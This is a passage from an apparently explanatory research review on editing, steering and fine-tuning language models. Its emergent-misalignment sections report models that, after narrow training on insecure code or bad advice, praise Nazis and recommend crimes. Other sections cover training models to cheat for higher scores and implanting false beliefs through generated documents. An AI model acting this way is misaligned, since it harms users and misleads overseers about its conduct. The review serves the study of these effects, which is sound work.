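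Researchers call changes to related facts *ripple effects*. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), Cohen and colleagues introduced the first systematic test of them in 2024. *PropMEND* (2025) describes the test's categories, which include facts that follow from the edited relation (giving someone a new brother also gives that brother a new sibling) and facts that require an extra step of reasoning. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got only 19 to 26% of the first kind right after 100 single edits. All three scored zero on questions that required reaching the new answer from a different subject.

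*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a newer method that scores 9.4% higher on such chains, on average, than the best earlier method, and 15.8% higher on chains of four facts. But the researchers gave each method the other changed facts in the chain, so the methods didn't have to infer them.

Training on many texts spreads a fact further than a narrow edit does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used each claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it held on to the claim in a debate. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that restricts updates to directions unused by the facts being preserved, did poorly throughout. It may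 have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each detailed claim into single sentences for it.

Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents per claim often succeeded, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. At first, the model also brought up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions, but mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the generated documents reduced this. Fine-tuning therefore changed the fact most thoroughly, but another method was more local. A fact's consequences are part of the intended change, so an edit that leaves them all untouched is too narrow.

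### Thousands of edits

Small side effects can add up. Suppose each of 10,000 edits changes an unrelated value by 1% of the size of an edit, in a random direction. The total change is then about 1% × √10,000 = 100%, or about the size of one full edit. If all the changes were in the same direction, the total would be 100 times as large.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies two causes of failure. New edits overwrite earlier ones, and the weights drift so far from their original values that the model breaks down. Several methods that avoid both problems rescale each update using statistics from earlier edits. Performance collapsed immediately when this rescaling was removed. The rescaling made successive updates nearly perpendicular and limited their size.

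Methods from 2026 protect general ability much better than the early ones. In *HiEdit* (2026), models edited with most older methods lost ability sharply after 5,000 edits, while those edited with the new method stayed close to the original model on most tests after 10,000 edits and still did well after 20,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its method preserved more of Llama3-8B's knowledge, mathematics and coding ability over 10,000 edits than ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning did. These results come from the developers of the new methods. Preserving general ability doesn't ensure that the edited facts work in new contexts. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists overfitting to the exact target text as a main weakness of existing methods, and reports improvement with up to 5,000 edits.

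### From facts to values

A successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact, and even an edit at the right location may change other things. The same applies to values. If a developer reduces flattery by changing one layer, the flattery may only be hidden and could return after further training. Even if the developer finds the weights that produce flattery, changing them could have side effects. But the developer may not need to find a unique location, since Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by editing it at any of many locations.

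Values are harder to edit than facts because they aren't tied to a single prompt. ROME takes its key from the name of a subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) adapts ROME to moral judgments by taking the key from a phrase that describes an action. Each edit targets the model's judgment of one kind of action, but honesty applies to every topic, so no phrase could supply its key. The failures on negated prompts also suggest a risk that an edit could make a model produce the word "honest" without making its answers more honest.

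Values also have no single right answer. Anyone can check whether a model places the Space Needle in Paris, but people disagree about whether a reply is tactful or flattering. They may also disagree about which other behaviors should change, such as whether a model that becomes more candid about essays should also become blunter with a frightened patient. Facts sometimes raise this problem too. Slocum and colleagues ask whether a year would still be the same length under a different law of gravity, and they settled such questions by describing the imagined world in detail before implanting the claim. A developer who edits a value needs a similar description of how the model should behave afterward to tell side effects from intended consequences.

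## Steering one value and measuring the others

A value such as honesty has no standard prompt to edit, but developers can collect many examples of it. Steering turns such examples into a direction in the activations and leaves the weights alone. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the value, such as a candid and a flattering reply to the same message.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activations at one layer. Subtract the average for the flattering texts from the average for the candid ones. The result is the *steering vector* v.
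3. As the model answers new prompts, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv. A negative strength α pushes the model the other way.
4. Score the answers with and without steering on the target value, on other values and on general ability.

Researchers choose the layer and the strength α by trial and error on separate prompts. If α is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the output becomes incoherent.

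Repeating this for several values gives a table with a row for each steered value and a column for each measured value. The score changes below are invented.

| Steered toward | Candor | Warmth | Caution | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candor | +0.9 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Warmth | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Caution | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The diagonal entries, from +0.9 to +0.7, are the intended changes, and all the other entries are side effects. Each pair of values needs two entries, because steering toward candor may reduce warmth more than steering toward warmth reduces candor.

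In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) filled in a table like this for 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Most of the behaviors are habits, such as thoroughness, rather than values. About 50 of the steering vectors in each model reliably changed their own target behavior. Of the other entries in those rows, 33 to 50% were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

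Many of these side effects were related. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounted for no more than 10%, so these behaviors don't normally vary together this closely.

The side effects also depended on which of two values was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of values where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this difference. Similarity measures of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered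 text to estimate how a change at one layer affects later layers. They got the sign right for 68 to 78% of the largest side effects they predicted.

### Three kinds of "good"

People easily distinguish the goodness of a kind deed from that of a correct sentence or an expensive watch. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models do too. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. For one test, they made four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For another, they added an irrelevant background object at four price levels. As a result, people's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammatical ratings and to the prices, with a correlation of 0.05 in each case.

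The models rated the same sentences. A model that separates the three kinds of value should have correlations near 0 in the table's two morality columns and near 1 in the other two.

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
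| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of two correct sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.8 to the one about abandoning children and 9.3 to the one about funding clean water. Morality affected the grammar ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings. Large closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no confusion between these values, but the number of parameters did not predict the degree of confusion across models.

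Bad deeds are also unpleasant to read about, so Cho and colleagues repeated the test with morally neutral sentences that varied in pleasantness. Pleasantness significantly affected grammar ratings in only one of 11 models, but it significantly affected price ratings in eight of 19. Pleasantness may therefore explain part of the confusion about price.

They then built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions and reversed each activation's component along it. Deleting the component instead had no reliable effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and improved its grammar ratings. Its ratings of animals' sizes did not change. Two other models gave similar results.

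Moral information was therefore interfering with the other two judgments. But reversing it is a poor fix because it makes the model's moral judgments worse.

Changing the prompt sometimes worked better. When the prompt defined economic value as what an object would cost to buy, regardless of morality, the correlation between price ratings and morality in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 0.89 to 0.01. Asking Qwen3 14B to reason before answering lowered the correlation from 0.76 to −0.03. These two models can evidently judge price separately from morality, though they don't by default. Neither prompt helped much in Gemma 3 4B, where the correlation stayed at 0.80 or higher.

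Outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. In OpenAI's, a sentence's position along the grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with morality and only 0.14 with grammar. Cho and colleagues suggest that the large chat models may contain the same entanglement and correct for it before answering. The embedding results are weak evidence for this, because embedding models are separate networks. The grammar direction also barely tracks grammar, which makes it a poor test of whether grammar is entangled with anything else.

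All these tests measure how models rate sentences. A model could confuse price with morality in its ratings but keep them separate in its actions, or the reverse.

### Two cultural axes

A well-known map based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) placed three small models on this map. They gave each model dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and recorded the probability it gave each option.

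They then steered along one axis at a time and calculated an *entanglement ratio*:

E = size of the shift on the other axis ÷ size of the shift on the intended axis

A value of 0 means only the intended axis moved, and a value of 1 means both moved equally. In the table, the prompt describes a person from the country whose values the model should match. Accuracy is measured on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

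| Model | E, vector only | E, vector and prompt | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, vector only | Accuracy, vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 58.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 60.8% | 56.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 73.4% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

With the vector alone, the unintended shift was on average about three-quarters as large as the intended one. General ability fell much less, so testing it would have revealed little of the unintended shift. The ratio of unintended to intended shift also varied between settings. With both the vector and the prompt, Llama's ratio was 0.36 for legal dilemmas but 0.83 for workplace ones.

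### Different methods, different side effects

The benchmark of Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, covers more behaviors and compares five steering methods on three main models. It has 18 datasets in nine areas, including bias, false statements, reasoning, moral judgment and social behaviors such as flattery. Two measures summarize each intervention:

- effectiveness = average over the target tests of (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)
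- entanglement = √(average over all other tests of (score after − score before)²)

Raising a target score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. If three other test scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 0.2, the entanglement is 0.1. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from canceling out, but it also counts unintended improvements as entanglement.

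The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for steering meant to reduce bias. A negative number means that bias got worse.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mean-difference direction | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Add a mean-difference vector | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Add the main direction of variation among the examples | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
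| Add the main direction of the differences between random pairs, at several layers | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

The last method had the best ratio in two models and the worst in the third. Even the high ratios come from small changes, since no method closed more than 20% of the gap on bias.

Social behaviors were the most vulnerable to side effects, with drops of up to 76%, while average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. Steering a model's tendency to refuse requests affected nearly every other area. Steering against false statements also shifted the models' political answers, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B.

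Siu and colleagues could reduce side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of a chosen type of prompt. Some side effects remained, and the method worked poorly for bias, where the steering switched on for too many ordinary prompts. They suggested superposition as a possible cause of the side effects but did not test this.

### Side effects that people share

Some of this coupling may be correct, because people's values are correlated too. Across countries, the correlation between the two cultural axes is 0.474, so a country one standard deviation further along one axis is on average 0.474 standard deviations further along the other. The models' ratios of 0.72 to 0.81 are higher, though they use different units. A difference between countries also doesn't show what would happen to a person's other values if one of them changed.

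*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed standard, psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the expected similarity between two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbors and −1 for opposites.

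In Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning turned it into an assistant, these expected similarities had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the similarities between mean-difference vectors. For vectors optimized directly to produce the desired answers, the correlation was at most 0.12 and not statistically significant. Both types of vector changed their target values about equally well, but mean-difference vectors tended to raise compatible values and lower conflicting ones, while optimized vectors affected related values less predictably. After instruction tuning, the correlation for mean-difference vectors fell to 0.24.

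To measure these effects on other values, Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted each vector's average effect, so a vector that raised every value could still appear to follow the human pattern. Developers also don't always want the human pattern. People who value achievement tend to value power as well, but a developer may want an assistant that strives to do well and has no interest in power. For that developer, the link between the two values is a side effect even if it matches the human one perfectly. The confusion between morality and grammar is a clearer error, because people don't share it.

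### An entangled model or a crude vector?

A poor steering vector can cause side effects even in a model where two values are completely separate. Suppose warmth lies along (1, 0) and flattery along (0, 1). Of the warm replies used to build the vector, 60% also flatter the user, compared with 10% of the cold ones. The mean difference between the two sets is then (1, 0.5). Steering with this vector adds half a unit of flattery for each unit of warmth, an entanglement ratio of 0.5. If flattery were equally common in both sets, the vector would be (1, 0) and the ratio would be zero.

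*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found signs of this problem with warmth and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Some examples written to show only one of these traits probably showed both. Making the steering vectors perpendicular reduced interference between traits but did not eliminate it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that mean-difference vectors push even the targeted behavior the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs.

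Better methods do less damage with the same target direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the new activation x must align with the target direction. Among the activations that meet this condition and keep the original length, they look for the one that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ describes how activations vary in ordinary text. It plays much the same role as the matrix C in ROME, by making changes more costly in directions the model uses heavily. At the same rate of successful steering, accuracy on general tests was up to 20% higher than with simple addition. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces some of the lost ability to steering that changes where attention heads attend, and reduces the loss by limiting that change. At least some side effects therefore come from the edit.

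Researchers can tell a crude vector from an entangled model by changing the steering method while keeping the model and target fixed. Siu and colleagues used different methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer claims that nothing in its prompt or training supports. One method also made the model contradict its prompts less often, while another made it do so more often. Since the model was the same, this difference must come from the methods. A side effect that persists across many methods is more likely to come from the model.

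A second check is to balance the examples used to build the steering vector. For the cultural axes, this means pairing secular options equally often with self-expression and with survival. If the vector still moves both axes, the examples are unlikely to be the reason.

Researchers can also look for the confusion without steering. The grammar and price ratings are the best evidence of entanglement here because the models confused these values in ordinary use, but some models could separate price from morality when the prompt defined economic value.

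The most demanding test is a wide search for a clean edit, one that changes the target value without changing the others. Any claim that values are entangled needs this search. Researchers would train a vector to change the target while penalizing changes to other values, then test it on new prompts and on values the penalty did not cover. The cultural values study and SteeringSafety chose their layers and strengths mainly for the effect on the target. A search for cleaner edits might find some, so their figures are upper limits on how entangled these values are on the prompts tested.

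## When narrow training changes a model's whole character

Steering works only while someone applies it, so developers usually change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can have much broader side effects. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Insecure code and two controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. Afterward the model sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code.

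Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it still wrote the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. So the effect depends on why the assistant appears to be writing insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

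The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The researchers had picked the eight because they showed interesting behavior, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

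### Evidence about the speaker, or shared directions?

Nadaf compares two explanations. In the first, the *inference account*, training data acts as evidence about what kind of speaker the model is. Models learn from ordinary text that an author's traits go together, for example that someone who sabotages code probably gives malicious advice too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer supplies insecure code without comment in 50% of answers, and a careful programmer does so in 5%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, they are even after three examples and 100 to 1 after five. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class, both programmers would provide it and the odds would not change. A network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training favors any change that makes the examples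 more likely, including strengthening a malicious character that the model can already imitate.

In the second explanation, the *accumulation account*, breadth is a by-product of training. If a training step shifts the weights by a small vector s, any other quantity M changes by approximately

change in M = s · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of M. Let M be the model's preference for a malicious answer to some question about history. Unless s and ∇M are perpendicular, training on code also changes that preference, and many small changes can add up.

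The two accounts predict different results:

| Test | Inference | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Same insecure code, innocent request | Little broad effect | Similar broad effect, since the weight changes are similar |
| Look for a shared "character" before the harmful training | It already exists | It need not exist |
| Remove that character's subspace during training | Prevents the broad effect | Leaves many other shared directions |
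| Spread the same amount of bad data over more subjects | Larger effect, because one narrow weakness no longer explains the data | No larger than from adding together the weight changes for each subject |

The original control favors inference. Both processes could still operate together.

### A subspace found before the harmful training

Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful fine-tuning:

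1. Have the model write a response under a neutral prompt.
2. Run the model on that same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The words are identical, so the difference reflects who is supposed to be speaking.
4. Repeat with other prompts and responses, and keep the four main directions of difference for each subject.

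Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sports. The four subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional layer would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The shared part overlapped by only 0.18 with a subspace built from differences in writing style, so it differed from style.

Nadaf then intervened on this *persona subspace*.

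| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Block weight updates along it throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary updates |
| Add it to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | None when adding a random vector |

The first and last rows are strong evidence that the model could already represent the character. The middle row shows that training can produce the effect without writing directly into the subspace. When the subspace is removed also matters, because removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

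Nadaf tried three edits to the finished model's weights, and all of them failed. The first subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the persona subspace, but that part was only 0.3% of the update, and the misalignment did not decrease. The second removed the subspace from the matrices that write into it. Adding a small amount of the persona to the activations then brought the misalignment back. The amount needed was the same as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the subspace had formed again. The third was meant to remove the model's tendency to be malicious but keep its ability to portray a malicious author, and it could not separate the two. All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, so a different kind of edit might still work.

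The successful intervention also lowered the model's score for giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment scale as the main result, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will lower it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment in particular or the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it probably accounts for less of the model's normal activity.

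Other results are compatible with accumulation. Nadaf calculated s · ∇M for the first training step and found that insecure code raised the preference for misaligned answers more than the same code with an educational request. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and harmless chat data had a slightly stronger effect than insecure code. After full training, the judge rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with the educational version, the reverse of what the inference account predicts. Nadaf also compared a model trained on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects with one made by adding together the weight changes from four single-subject models. The probability of misaligned answers rose more in the first model, but the probability of aligned answers rose too, and the preference for misaligned over aligned answers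 increased less than in the combined model. The judge's ratings also showed no reliable increase over training on one subject. All of these results come from one model and one fine-tuning method.

### Persona features and their sources

OpenAI researchers had reached a similar explanation a year earlier by studying models after the harmful training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model malicious, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

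Different training sets activated different mixtures of features. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and their sarcasm features were more active. Reasoning models trained through reinforcement learning to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Some features also become less active, and OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that restoring them re-aligned misaligned models. Anthropic has described an "Assistant Axis", a direction that tracks how far a model is behaving as its usual helpful character. Nadaf's persona subspace partly overlaps with this axis, but removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the axis during fine-tuning still reduced misalignment to 0.0%.

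Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's *persona vectors* in 2025. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, elicits responses with and without the trait, and computes a steering vector from those responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use such vectors to monitor or suppress a trait.

Using these directions to control training is harder. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering.

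Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where the features come from. In four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they found features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters whose activation rose after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with random features had almost no effect.

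Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features. The top documents often told stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The models may learn the character from villain stories, but the format or wording of the training examples seems to affect whether the assistant adopts it. The link to pretraining is indirect because the models' training data is undisclosed, so the researchers had to use a public collection of documents instead.

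### More than a switch to one evil character

If every misaligned model had adopted the same character, a direction that reduces misalignment in one should also reduce it in the others. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in one model that reduced misalignment in others trained on different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every misaligned model tested.

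The agreement is weaker across more varied data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment directions from different versions of Olmo-3.1-32B in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

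Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts would draw misaligned answers. They measured how far the original model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the harmful training prompts. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure uses averages over groups of prompts and the best layer for each model, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harm.

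This is good evidence against a uniform switch to an evil character, but it is compatible with a character that some prompts bring out more than others.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray different characters. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were at either end of the scale. The share rose to 48% after training on secure code and to 73% after training on insecure code.

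The measured consistency of repeated answers by the same character also fell, by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general. In one large model, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Tests of general knowledge showed no clear loss. Part of what looks like a new character may therefore be the model portraying all its characters more crudely.

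### A fragile measurement

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested, at least when models are trained on code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad advice works better than training on code in smaller models. Vetter and colleagues trained four models on bad advice, and all four had misalignment rates between 17 and 35%.

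*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement about one proposed remedy to the standard test's short prompts, because longer prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold also changes the rate, and that the rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

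Claims about how easily the effect reverses are similarly fragile. Wang and colleagues realigned their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a fast recovery, but much of it came from differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, further harmful training made the models misaligned again. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in that study's data, so it doesn't show that earlier results had the same flaw.

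### Trying to keep the change narrow

A simple precaution is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task beforehand. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved general alignment without increasing training error. Stopping early may just leave the last part of the narrow task unlearned.

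Another approach, *interleaving*, mixes harmless examples into the training data. It seems to work until the test questions resemble the harmful examples. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

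The educational control has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset seemed aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. The innocent request therefore did not completely block the broad change in GPT-4.1, although the simplest version of the inference account predicts that it would.

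*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a shortcut. If every training prompt that mentions a medical situation has a bad answer, the model can learn to behave badly whenever such a situation comes up. Ordinary harmless examples don't correct this, because they never pair a medical situation with a good answer. For the same reason, image classifiers kept relying on a misleading box when their new training pictures contained no boxes.

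Mai and Kaczér therefore took opening sentences from the harmful dataset and attached them to copies of harmless requests, keeping the good answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the same number of added examples in each case. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions | General questions after a medical cue | Requests for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
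| Bad medical advice only | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| With ordinary harmless examples | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| With harmless examples in borrowed contexts | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |

The new method reduced the rate after a cue to 2.6% for bad security advice and 6.1% for bad legal advice. The narrow habit remained almost unchanged in every case. Copies without the borrowed sentences did not help, so the improvement came from the contexts. These results come from one small model, and the method covers only cues that appear in the training prompts.

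The character a model plays during training also matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to cheat for a higher score under a prompt that gave them a persona, such as "Playful Mentor". The cheating spread much more widely when the researchers had first made the model respond under that prompt as it does by default. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding examples of GPT-4.1 describing itself to the training data reduced misalignment more than adding harmless data did.

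### Character moves more easily than a habit

A single direction can make a model malicious on many subjects, and a brief period of training can undo much of the change. Confining the bad behavior to one subject takes more care. Soligo and colleagues made a model misaligned by training only nine small additions to its weights. Six contributed to general misalignment, and two were specific to the subject of the training data. In a later study, they argued that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject.

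But the habit of writing insecure code and the broadly misaligned character are different mechanisms. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on good health advice, its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, yet it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. The borrowed contexts also kept the habit while removing most of the broad effect. Emergent misalignment is weak evidence that the two are inseparable, because they are separable if any edit can separate them. It is much better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning will not separate them by default.

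The same problem could affect a developer who fine-tunes a model to stop flattering users. If the candid replies in the training data are also cold, the model may become colder on every subject. The developer can reduce that risk by balancing the examples, as with steering vectors, or by adding conversations in similar contexts where the model's behavior should stay the same. The tests also need prompts that resemble the training data, because the change may appear on those prompts but not on general questions.

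## Changing the goal of an agent that plans

Steering and fine-tuning change what a model tends to do. If a model plans, developers might be able to change its goal directly. An agent that plans compares possible sequences of actions and picks one that it predicts will reach its goal. If one part of the network holds the goal and another does the planning, developers could replace the goal and keep the planning ability.

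Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, called this "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the process the agent uses to search for plans and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then point the search process at that concept. They would still have to choose a good goal, but would no longer have to worry that training had given the agent a different one. Wentworth doubted that the method was robust enough for a superintelligent system, for which a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

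Retargeting works only if four things are true:

- The agent has a general planner that can work toward many goals.
- It represents its goal apart from the planner.
- It uses that representation in every situation.
- Developers can write the new goal in the same form.

Commenters on the post doubted the first two. One expected trained systems to rely mostly on shortcuts, because searching through a huge number of plans is slow. If an agent considers only ten plans, its behavior depends mainly on whatever proposes those ten. Another pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose shortcuts estimate whether a move helps to win. Those shortcuts would be of little use to an engine that had to collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts serve many goals. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance gives a rough estimate of the walking distance between any two points.

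The last condition may fail too. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a network may have only a very fuzzy concept of what its developers care about.

### The cheese and the corner

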